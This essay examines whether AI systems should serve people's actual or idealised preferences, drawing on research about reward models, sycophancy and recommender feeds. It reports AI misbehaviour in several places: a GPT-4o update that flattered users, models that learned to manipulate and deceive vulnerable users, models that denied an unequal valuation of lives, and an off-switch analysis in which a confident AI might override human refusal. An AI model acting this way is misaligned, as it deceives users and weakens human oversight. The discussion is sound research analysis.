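
Because the scores are numbers, they satisfy two of the consistency axioms, completeness and transitivity, however the raters choose. Training then aims for the highest average score, which treats r as a utility function. The procedure therefore produces a Homo economicus even if none of the raters resembles one.

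Suppose raters compare three replies to a man thinking of leaving a steady job. Reply A is encouraging, B is cautious and C is blunt. Seventy per cent prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 70 per cent prefer C to A. To match the first two results, A must score 0.85 higher than B, and B must score 0.85 higher than C. A then scores about 1.7 higher than C, which predicts that 84 per cent of raters will prefer A to C, but only 30 per cent do.

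If raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three replies the same score. This is because the best-fitting scores always make each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 70 times against B and 30 times against C, so it wins 100 of its 200 comparisons. B and C also win 100 each. Equal scores predict 50 wins for each reply in each pairing, which also adds up to 100. The scores are the same as if the raters had chosen at random, even though a clear majority preferred one reply in every pair.

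Such a cycle, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, could come from consistent raters who disagree with each other or from a group that includes raters who contradict themselves. If each majority is two-thirds, every rater might be consistent, with a third ranking the replies A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. If each majority is 70 per cent and every rater judges all three pairs, at least a tenth of the raters must have circular preferences themselves. An assistant should treat these two kinds of people differently. It could give consistent people the reply that each prefers, while someone who contradicts herself might want to see her answers side by side. But the assistant cannot tell from equal scores which kind of person is asking.

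A cycle of preferences can also turn into a ranking by accident, with the order depending on which pair the engineers happened to ask about most often. If raters compare A with B twice as often as they compare the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last, even though 70 per cent prefer C to A and 70 per cent prefer B to C.

An engineer who looked for the conflict could find it, because even the best scores predict these choices less accurately than a plain table of percentages would. But datasets often contain only one or a few judgements on each pair, too few to tell a cycle from noise. Some developers ask raters to rank several answers at once, which prevents any single rater from reporting a cycle.

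Ordinary disagreement disappears in a similar way. A gap of 0.85 fits equally well a population in which everyone picks A 70 per cent of the time and one in which 70 per cent of people always pick A and the rest never do. Raters also judge which answer would suit a stranger, often under written guidelines, rather than choosing for themselves, so their choices are not quite revealed preferences in the economist's sense. Their judgement can also be a poor guide to what helps the stranger, as when they favour answers that agree with the user and so teach the model to flatter.

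### Preferences in place of values

Alignment researchers often describe this work as teaching AI human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what alignment researchers mean by "values". They began with four influential papers on training models from human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two members of the team read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it.

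The table gives some of their results, with the share of cases in which two readers gave the same answer. The last column, Cohen's kappa, adjusts for agreement by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Finding | Share of papers | Readers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Let preferences stand for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
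| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Do not say which group's values they mean | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Describe values "thinly", without social context | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |
| Treat values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

The findings about preferences and utility are fairly secure. Two readers disagreed in one case out of four on whether a paper defined values, so 79 per cent is a rough figure, and the last two rows provide little information. Smart and colleagues write that agreement averaged about 85 per cent, but the fifteen figures they list average 70. They also write that 29 papers stated how many people had rated answers and that 77 per cent of the papers using human raters did not, which would require more papers than the whole sample contains.

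The choice of papers also made some of these results likely. The four papers the review started from all concern learning from human feedback, so papers that cite them will tend to use preferences and reward maximisation. Smart and colleagues accept that this makes the high figure for utility maximisation unsurprising. The review is therefore good evidence about one large branch of alignment research up to 2024, but weaker evidence about the whole field or what companies do now.

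Smart and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who uses this framework is committed to believing that people's values are individual, rational, unchanging and reducible to one scale. That seems too strong, because an engineer can use Bradley–Terry scores for convenience without believing this, just as an economist can assign each job-seeker one home in a model without believing that everyone has exactly one. The team that trained InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, was careful to limit its claims. In a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, it said the method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense. But this caveat does not change what the system optimises, which is why *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 critique on which Smart and colleagues build,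 objects to the framework itself.

### Do language models expect people to be rational?

Language models also learn about people from their training text, separately from any reward model. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested what five models from 2024 had learned. They asked the models to predict what a person would choose in 9,831 decisions between gambles, such as 5 dollars for certain or an even chance of 10, each of which at least fifteen people had already faced. They compared the predictions with the people's choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout.

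People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, its predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule. The best correlation between any model's predictions and people's actual choices was 0.64. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were closer to noise, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to make no use of the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the people had done.

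The rule in this experiment is stricter than the consistency axioms. Someone who takes 5 dollars over a 50% chance of 11 dollars breaks the rule but may satisfy every axiom, because the next 6 dollars may be worth less to her than the first 5. The models therefore predicted that people would be indifferent to risk. Hanson listed this indifference among economists' starting assumptions, but the axioms do not require it. An assistant that assumes it could treat ordinary caution as an arithmetic mistake.

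In a second experiment, the models instead had to infer what people wanted from what they chose. They read 47 decisions about sweets or electric shocks and judged how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular item. Someone who takes one sweet and gives up two others shows a stronger liking for it than someone who had no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking of the decisions about sweets had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. Both rankings were close to the predictions of a formula that assumes people choose rationally, since people also tend to interpret each other's behaviour as rational.

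This makes the assumption hard to notice. If Joe takes the cake from the front of the counter, an assistant may conclude that he likes cake, and his friends will find this natural because they would have concluded the same. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, one to meet people's expectations and one to imitate their behaviour. Centaur, the model trained on millions of choices in psychological experiments, predicts people far better than an untuned chatbot does, so the chatbots' picture of people as rational reflects how developers trained them, not a fixed limit of the technology.

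A model can also overestimate how kind people are. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. GPT-4o's average estimate of how often others would return cooperation was 67 per cent. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, 31 per cent of people did so, and participants had guessed 28 per cent. The instructions described the opponent only as another participant, so GPT-4o's estimate may not have been about a typical person. Two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in this game and predicted little cooperation from others, much like the older, selfish Homo economicus. What AI systems take people to be therefore depends on the model and the task.

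### Simulated people

These expectations matter more when developers use a model in place of the people it is meant to serve. Smart and colleagues found many papers that used language models instead of human raters to decide which of two answers was better, on the grounds that people are expensive, slow and unreliable about their own preferences. Smart and colleagues call this trend "alignment without humans".

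A model may apply an external standard more reliably than a tired human rater, but difficulty arises when the question is what somebody wants. If a simulated rater predicts that people choose by average payout, it will reward advice that suits such people, and no cautious human will be there to object. Liu and colleagues warn that policies based on simulated choices could mislead just as those based on Homo economicus do.

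The problem may change as models improve. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models the experiments that psychologists use to find biases in people. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like humans, while on questions about beliefs the advanced models were often rational. These were the models' own answers, not predictions of what people would do, so they do not overturn Liu and colleagues' result, but they suggest that a simulated rater may not always err by being too rational. A newer model might reproduce the human preference for certainty, and a developer would still have to decide whether to treat that as a bias and remove it.

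### Do the models have utility functions themselves?

If a model's own choices follow a single ranking of outcomes, it may tend to supply rankings that its user lacks. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for such a ranking in each of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug, receiving 5,000 dollars or physicists discovering a new particle, and asked each model to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair twenty times, ten of them with the order reversed, and used a close relative of the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a utility to every outcome.

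The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs the researchers had held back, against 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Larger models had more orderly preferences, and in the largest ones fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Their valuations of gambles also came closer to the average value of the outcomes, as expected utility requires. But the larger models became more like people in how they discounted the future, following a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens, a pattern that leads people to change their minds about saving.

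Some of this consistency comes from the method. The model could answer only "A" or "B", so it could not reply that a mug and a particle were incomparable. If it always chose the first option, the researchers' averaging would record an even split, which looks like indifference rather than contradiction. Neither point explains the 92 per cent, because a model that followed the order of the options would have no preferences for a utility function to predict. The result shows that GPT-4o ranked these outcomes quite consistently, but whether it wants any of them is a separate question, as it was for Steiner's thermostat.

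Smart and colleagues doubt that this should surprise anyone, because developers train models with methods drawn from rational choice theory. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of models from different companies become more similar as the models get larger, and suggest that this is because the models learn from overlapping text. Both the training methods and the shared text could play a part. The models' rankings also included preferences that nobody had asked for. For example, the models valued the lives of people in different countries unequally, but denied this when the researchers asked them directly.

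To change such rankings, Mazeika and colleagues proposed training models to copy the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot who discuss an issue and try to agree. They simulated one by drawing profiles of citizens from United States census data and having a language model play each role. After training on the results, a small Llama model matched the assembly's majority on 90.6 per cent of test questions, up from 73.2 per cent. No citizens took part, so the model learned from another model's predictions of what a cross-section of Americans would want.

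### Training an economic man on purpose

Lu and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o act like two kinds of person. One version was meant to be *homo economicus*, here meaning a selfish person. The other was meant to be *homo moralis*, who gives equal weight to their own payoff and to the payoff they would get if the other player acted as they do, an idea associated with Kant. For each version, they wrote 400 examples of the two-stage prisoner's dilemma, with different payoffs and fully worked reasoning.

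In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the other gets 90. The examples assume that others return cooperation 28 per cent of the time and cooperate after a defection 11 per cent of the time. The selfish player moving first expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34, or about 47 points, from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38, or about 44, from defecting, so it cooperates. Moving second, after the other player has cooperated, it defects and takes 90 instead of 81. For *homo moralis*, cooperating when moving first and returning cooperation when moving second is worth about 65 on its own scale. Cooperating when moving first but defecting after the other player has cooperated is worth about 57, because two players who both did that would average only 62 points each.

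| Player | Cooperates when moving first | Returns cooperation | Cooperates after a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the earlier experiment | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before the extra training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| *Homo economicus* version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| *Homo moralis* version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Four hundred examples were enough to change how GPT-4o played, whereas describing the desired character in its instructions had not produced stable behaviour. But the new characters were incomplete. The selfish version always cooperated when it moved first, even when its stated expectations about the other player made that a mistake. Lu and colleagues suspect the way they selected their examples caused this.

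Its answers about self-driving cars were stranger. The researchers described a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save twenty pedestrians and asked, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the model was to buy one. The selfish version averaged 87.5 if the other passenger was a colleague and 20 if it was a relative. Lu and colleagues attribute this drop to self-interest, since the personal stakes are higher with a relative. But a selfish buyer would want the car that protects its passengers, and the selfish version gave that car an average rating below 2 in both cases. People preferred the protective car. GPT-4o's earlier safety training may have persisted through the new training, a possibility that Lu and colleagues raise about its moral answers in general.

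The experiment shows how easily a developer can change an AI's goals in a narrow setting, but both versions of those goals came from a utility function. *Homo moralis* is more generous than *Homo economicus*, but it also has stable preferences and a formula for applying them. Training an AI on it makes the AI less selfish, but no more like a user who cannot decide between a career in law and one in music.

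### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models about users

Companies also give their models instructions in ordinary language, which can mention two conflicting wants without measuring them on a single scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long document of this kind in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the document is a crucial part of training and directly shapes what Claude does. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* adds that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to the document's ideals.

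Under the January constitution, Claude should mostly act on what users want now. It should help people on their own terms and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude may say so but should then fix it her way. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only himself, Claude should weigh his welfare against his autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

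Claude's constitution warns against serving short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests, and it makes a user's reliance on Claude acceptable partly on the condition that she would endorse it on reflection. Suppose a woman asks Claude to write her Spanish homework every evening. If she only needs to pass a compulsory course, she may be content with this. If she has said that she wants to speak the language, she would probably not endorse it, and Claude should help her practise. This appeals to an idealised preference, although a modest one that starts from something she has said.

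OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company presents as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Under the 2025 versions, the model should follow the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, and avoid flattery. It should also consider the user's broader goals where it knows them, and speak up when a request seems to work against those goals. Once it has raised its concern, it should normally accept the user's explicit decision.

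The Spec relies more on goals a user already has, or that the model may presume she has, than on what she would think after reflection. Under the Spec, the model should assume by default that people want to learn, improve themselves and find the truth. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a flattering one. It would lead the model to nudge the Spanish student towards practising even if she hadn't said she wanted to learn, though she could overrule the model by insisting.

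Both companies therefore have their models leave most decisions about a person's own life to the person typing. What she would want if she were better informed or thinking longer term serves mainly as a reason for the model to speak up. Neither document contains a procedure for working out what that would be. "On reflection" might mean after a minute's thought or after ten years of regret, and Joe would give different answers about the cake at the counter and at the mirror. The model has to guess which answer counts, usually from a few lines of conversation.

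How closely the models follow these texts is a separate question. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe the Spec as a "north star" that OpenAI keeps revising, and introduce tests that measure how well its models comply. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses. To rank two answers, Claude has to apply the constitution's careful language about impulses and long-term interests, but the ranking records only which answer it judged better.

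## Should an AI serve people's preferences as they are?

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly have their models leave decisions about a user's life to the user. The case for this holds even if she is inconsistent or poorly informed, because it is her life, she can object when an AI misreads her, and she need not trust anyone's theory about what a better version of her would want.

Whether an AI should serve people's actual preferences depends largely on which ones. A woman's actual preferences include both what she taps on her phone at midnight and what she would say about it the next morning. Evidence from social media and chatbots counts strongly against serving impulsive preferences, but an AI could often avoid the problem by serving the ones people would endorse on reflection. Other objections also apply to what people want after careful thought, since those wants may be spiteful, resigned, or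 changed by an AI.

### Why take people as they are?

Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, proposes an alternative in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Welfare economists usually write as if they were advising a benevolent ruler, but Sugden addresses the people themselves and asks what arrangements each of them could accept. He argues that everyone has reason to want more opportunity, meaning access to whatever they may turn out to want, if others are willing to supply it. This argument doesn't require consistent preferences. If Joe wants fruit on Monday and cake on Tuesday, he benefits from a cafeteria that sells both. Sugden sees him as one continuing person who treats both choices as his own, even if no rule connects them.

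Some people want fewer opportunities. A dieter, for example, might prefer that the cafeteria had no cake. Sugden doubts that such wishes are as common as behavioural economists suppose, but an AI can respect them even if they are. If the dieter asks his assistant to leave cake off the shopping list, it can follow that actual preference without working out what an idealised version of him would want. It is harder to say what the assistant should do if he later asks for cake after all, because his two requests conflict.

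Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that planners rarely know enough to correct people. They would have to know what someone truly prefers, how large her bias is, what she already does about it and how it interacts with her other biases. Suppose a woman with a weakness for biscuits keeps none at home. An AI that notices the weakness and steers her away from biscuits in cafés may correct for something she has already corrected for herself. Or suppose a smoker cares too little about his future health but also overestimates the dangers of smoking. If an AI corrects only the second mistake, he may smoke more.

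An assistant with access to years of someone's messages might have information about the empty biscuit tin, which weakens the factual part of this argument. But more data would not show which of her habits are biases, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. The company that runs the assistant may also profit more from one view of her better self than from another.

When an AI that serves a user's actual preferences gets them wrong, she can tell it so, and her complaint is strong evidence of the mistake. An AI that serves a corrected version of her could attribute the same complaint to the error it is correcting. Since any AI will sometimes misread people, this is perhaps the best practical reason for starting from actual preferences.

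Thaler and Sunstein answer critics of paternalism by using the example of a cafeteria to show that somebody has to present every choice in some way. Similarly, an assistant that suggests three hotels must put one of them first. Thaler and Sunstein argue that if influence is unavoidable, it may as well help people, provided that they can easily choose something else.

An AI cannot be perfectly neutral, but that doesn't mean it must rank hotels by what an ideal customer would pick. It could rank them by price because the customer mentioned price, tell her so and let her re-sort the list. The argument for an idealised standard is stronger when a woman asks whether to leave her husband, because there is no equivalent of sorting by price and whichever consideration the AI mentions first may sway her.

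### Russell's uncertain machine

Stuart Russell, who co-invented inverse reinforcement learning, gives the best-known proposal for an AI that serves people's own preferences in *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them ultimately from human behaviour. By preferences, Russell means everything a person might care about, including the distant future. He does not want the machine to take every action at face value, because people sometimes act against their own preferences. For example, the Go champion Lee Sedol wanted to win when he played a losing move against the program AlphaGo.

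Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to let people stop it. Russell worked this out with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to cancel a user's gym membership. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that cancelling would benefit her by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance that it would harm her by 10.

- If it cancels without asking, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 units.
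- If it does nothing, the benefit is 0.
- If it asks her, and she always judges correctly, she agrees only when cancelling is good for her, so the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10, or 6 units.

The assistant therefore asks, and accepts her refusal. Now suppose that she judges wrongly with probability e. Asking is then worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting alone only if she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. If the assistant becomes 95 per cent sure that she should cancel, it has reason to ask only if she is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. If the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, the assistant defers only when it considers her judgement more reliable than its own.

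Russell's machine defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want, so it might start overruling their objections as it grows more confident about what they want and how often they err. On Sugden's argument, by contrast, if a woman has authority over her own gym membership, her refusal should settle the matter however sure the AI is. A designer who wants the AI to respect her refusal even when it is confident she is wrong has to build that in separately.

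### Feeds that follow clicks

Social media companies have tried serving revealed preferences on a large scale. Their ranking algorithms predict what each user will click on, reply to or linger over, and show more of it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

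Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual spread of the ratings), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and left users feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter's own tests had found that this algorithm kept people on the site longer, even though, at least for politics, it chose tweets they said they wanted less.

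Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The original selection may have included few civil tweets from opponents, so a platform with more material might do better. Still, people can deliberately prefer a one-sided feed, and an AI that served their stated preferences would supply it.

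Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how clicks could mislead even a platform that cared only about its users. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest hoped someone would take the bowl away. In their model, a user has an impulsive side, which continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a deliberate side, which decides the rest of the time.

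Suppose a user finds an average of ten videos worth watching in an evening. While her interest lasts, each is worth 1.5 units to her, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth 1 unit. After that the videos are worth nothing to her, but each one has a probability p of drawing her into the next before she can think about leaving. She then watches an average of p/(1 − p) videos that she doesn't want, so her average net benefit is

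10 × (1.5 − 1) − p/(1 − p).

| Chance that a video draws her into the next (p) | Average number watched | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

A platform that measured only viewing time would count each row as an improvement on the one before. But her deliberate side can foresee the loss, so in the last case she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why heavy users sometimes suddenly delete their accounts. Sessions can also get longer because the videos have become more interesting, and viewing time alone doesn't show which has happened.

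The model does not show how many people resemble this user, and it assumes that her "actual" preferences are those of her deliberate side. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would object to that assumption if she enjoyed her impulsive evenings but felt guilty about them. The assumption is more convincing if she has deleted her account or asked for a limit on her viewing time, because she has then made her own view clear. In any case, the objection is to inferring preferences from momentary behaviour, which a system could avoid by asking users what they want.

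### Chatbots that agree too much

Asking people what they want may not be enough if someone is flattering them when they answer. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. A clear example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

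The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company sided with the users. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

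Sycophancy did not disappear with that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In one test, they gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer of each of these posts to be at fault, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

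The researchers also ran experiments on how sycophancy affects people. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one modified to be less agreeable. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured intentions rather than actual apologies, and the conflicts were fairly minor. Even so, a company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would be rewarding answers that make users less willing to repair their relationships.

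Research summarised in *SWAY* (2026), a study of how to measure sycophancy, also found that agreeable models made people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) notes that Jared Moore and colleagues found many sycophantic messages in the chat logs of users who had suffered psychological harm. Logs from harmed users alone cannot show how often such conversations cause harm.

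However, people do not always prefer more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or extremely sycophantic, and compared these three versions with the default model. When a simulated user pressed each version to abandon its answers to factual questions, the objective version was 82 per cent accurate, the default model 60 per cent and the extremely sycophantic version 9 per cent. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or asked it for comments on their emails. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default model.

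The character people used did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed moderate effects. The ratings also do not show that people dislike accuracy, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions, whereas their participants discussed matters such as a four-day working week, on which there was often no correct answer. People may have disliked the objective character's manner instead.

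In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people asked for truthfulness from AI more often than for any other quality. An AI that followed this general wish would sometimes disappoint its users during a conversation, but it would still serve a preference they actually have. The evidence on sycophancy therefore counts mainly against training on immediate approval. Sycophancy becomes a deeper problem if months of agreement change what a person wants from an AI, so that she no longer asks for the truth even when she thinks about it calmly.

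### When the AI can change what people want

An AI whose job is to satisfy people's preferences can succeed by changing the world to fit those preferences, or by changing the preferences to fit what it can easily provide. Training can lead it to change people's preferences if doing so raises its score, even if nobody programs it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly towards everyone else.

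Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out why this happens. Most training methods treat a person as having one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, let the function depend on her state of mind, θ, which the AI can influence. A recommender system that tries to please her at every moment then maximises a sum in which the judge may change from one step to the next:

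U = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …,

where each a is something the AI does and R is how she rates it in her state of mind at the time.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, even if he would come to like them, and he rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him the theories does equally well over two steps and 100 points better over three. Any AI that looks at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. An AI that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but looking one step ahead encourages other kinds of influence, such as clickbait that gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later.

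Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count and find weaknesses in all of them. The table gives five of the eight.

| Preferences that the AI serves | What it does to Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him | Rewards any change in him that pays off later |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him | Ignores his earlier objections |
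| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
| Those he would have had at each moment without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for improvements that only the AI could bring |
| Those of every possible Bob, each of whom must find the result at least as good as having no AI | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing at all |

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences may still change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI serving his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he would be miserable and no longer have that ambition.

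Excluding preferences produced by manipulation, as Bob's story suggests we should, requires a judgement about which influences are legitimate. The formula doesn't contain that judgement, and the same numbers could apply to a teenager who hates her first violin lesson and later loves to play. Asking people to reflect doesn't supply it either, since Bob may have thought about his theories for years and be ready to defend them. The objection therefore applies to considered preferences as well as impulses.

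A partial remedy is for people to say in advance which kinds of influence they accept. A dieter may ask for encouragement but not for frightening statistics, and an AI can treat both requests as actual preferences. Carroll and colleagues are also cautiously hopeful, because people often help friends through changes of mind in acceptable ways without a general theory of how to do so. However, friends are not usually scored on how satisfied they leave each other, as an AI may be with its users.

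### Spite and resignation

Some people want to hurt others, and may still want to after long thought. A man who has planned for years to ruin his former business partner has a considered preference. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to satisfy people's informed preferences, but excluded those arising from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Gabriel suggests letting users direct an AI within fixed limits, modelled on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else.

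With limits of this kind, an AI can still serve the man's other preferences as they are, so malice is an objection only to the claim that an AI should do whatever its user wants. Somebody has to decide what counts as harm, as legislators and judges already do.

Adaptive preferences, which people have shaped to fit their lack of opportunities, are more troubling because satisfying them can harm the people who have them. Jon Elster named his book on the subject *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, who were among the most deprived people in the region. The survey covered health rather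 than wants, but someone who doesn't consider herself ill is unlikely to ask for a doctor.

An AI that waited for such a woman's request would leave her untreated, and one that learned from her behaviour would find that she managed with very little. Thinking harder might not change her mind if everyone she knows lives the same way. Information might change it, and an AI could tell her what treatment exists and what it costs without assuming that she wants it. But some people know what they lack and have stopped wanting it because wanting it was painful. The objection applies even to their informed and considered preferences.

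Resignation can be hard to tell from good sense. A runner who injures her knee and takes up swimming has also adapted to a loss of opportunity, and an AI that kept reminding her of marathons would be cruel. Elster distinguishes the fox, who deceives himself without noticing, from people who deliberately change their desires to suit their circumstances, but the two can look the same from outside. The philosopher Serene Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders often mistake a sensible bargain for a distorted preference. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may want more for herself but be trying to avoid a beating. Offering people real alternatives and seeing whether they take them would respect their authority better than presuming to know what they want, although an AI can seldom provide alternatives such as a safe home or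 an income.

### Humans in the service of ants

A further objection concerns options that people have no concepts for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' wishes as the ants understand them. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He writes short memoirs by humans who serve the ants in different ways, and in several of them a fungus arrives that can destroy whole colonies.

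In the first memoir, humans do only what ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never develop science, so when ants start dying in large numbers, the humans have no idea why. In the fifth memoir, humans may study whatever they like but may take only actions that ants would recognise. They identify the fungus killing the ants and lead infected ants away from the colony, but they cannot make an antifungal drug because no ant could understand one, and many colonies collapse.

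Letting the humans act however they like is dangerous too. In the second memoir, they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, nor can they understand it afterwards. The rule about recognisable actions exists to prevent such schemes, and it also rules out the drug.

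In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that they would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that could understand it would have to be very different from real ants. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for them.

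This objection applies even to people who deliberate carefully and have strong wills, just as an ant that thought carefully still couldn't ask for an antifungal. But the gap between people and AI may not be like the gap between ants and people. People can learn, ask questions and delegate. Conitzer allows that AI might surpass people by less than the comparison implies, or only in some respects, though he is unsure that anyone could be confident of this.

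The comparison with ants is also weaker for means than for ends. Patients take drugs whose chemistry they could never understand, because they know what it is to be ill and want to get better. A person can likewise ask an AI to cure her by methods she doesn't understand, although she then has to trust that those methods aren't harmful. But if she can't conceive of the result itself, as an ant can't conceive of travel near the speed of light, she has no present preference about it for an AI to serve. An AI that served only her actual preferences could not pursue such options, however good they might be.

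## Why and how would an AI serve what people would want if they were better informed?

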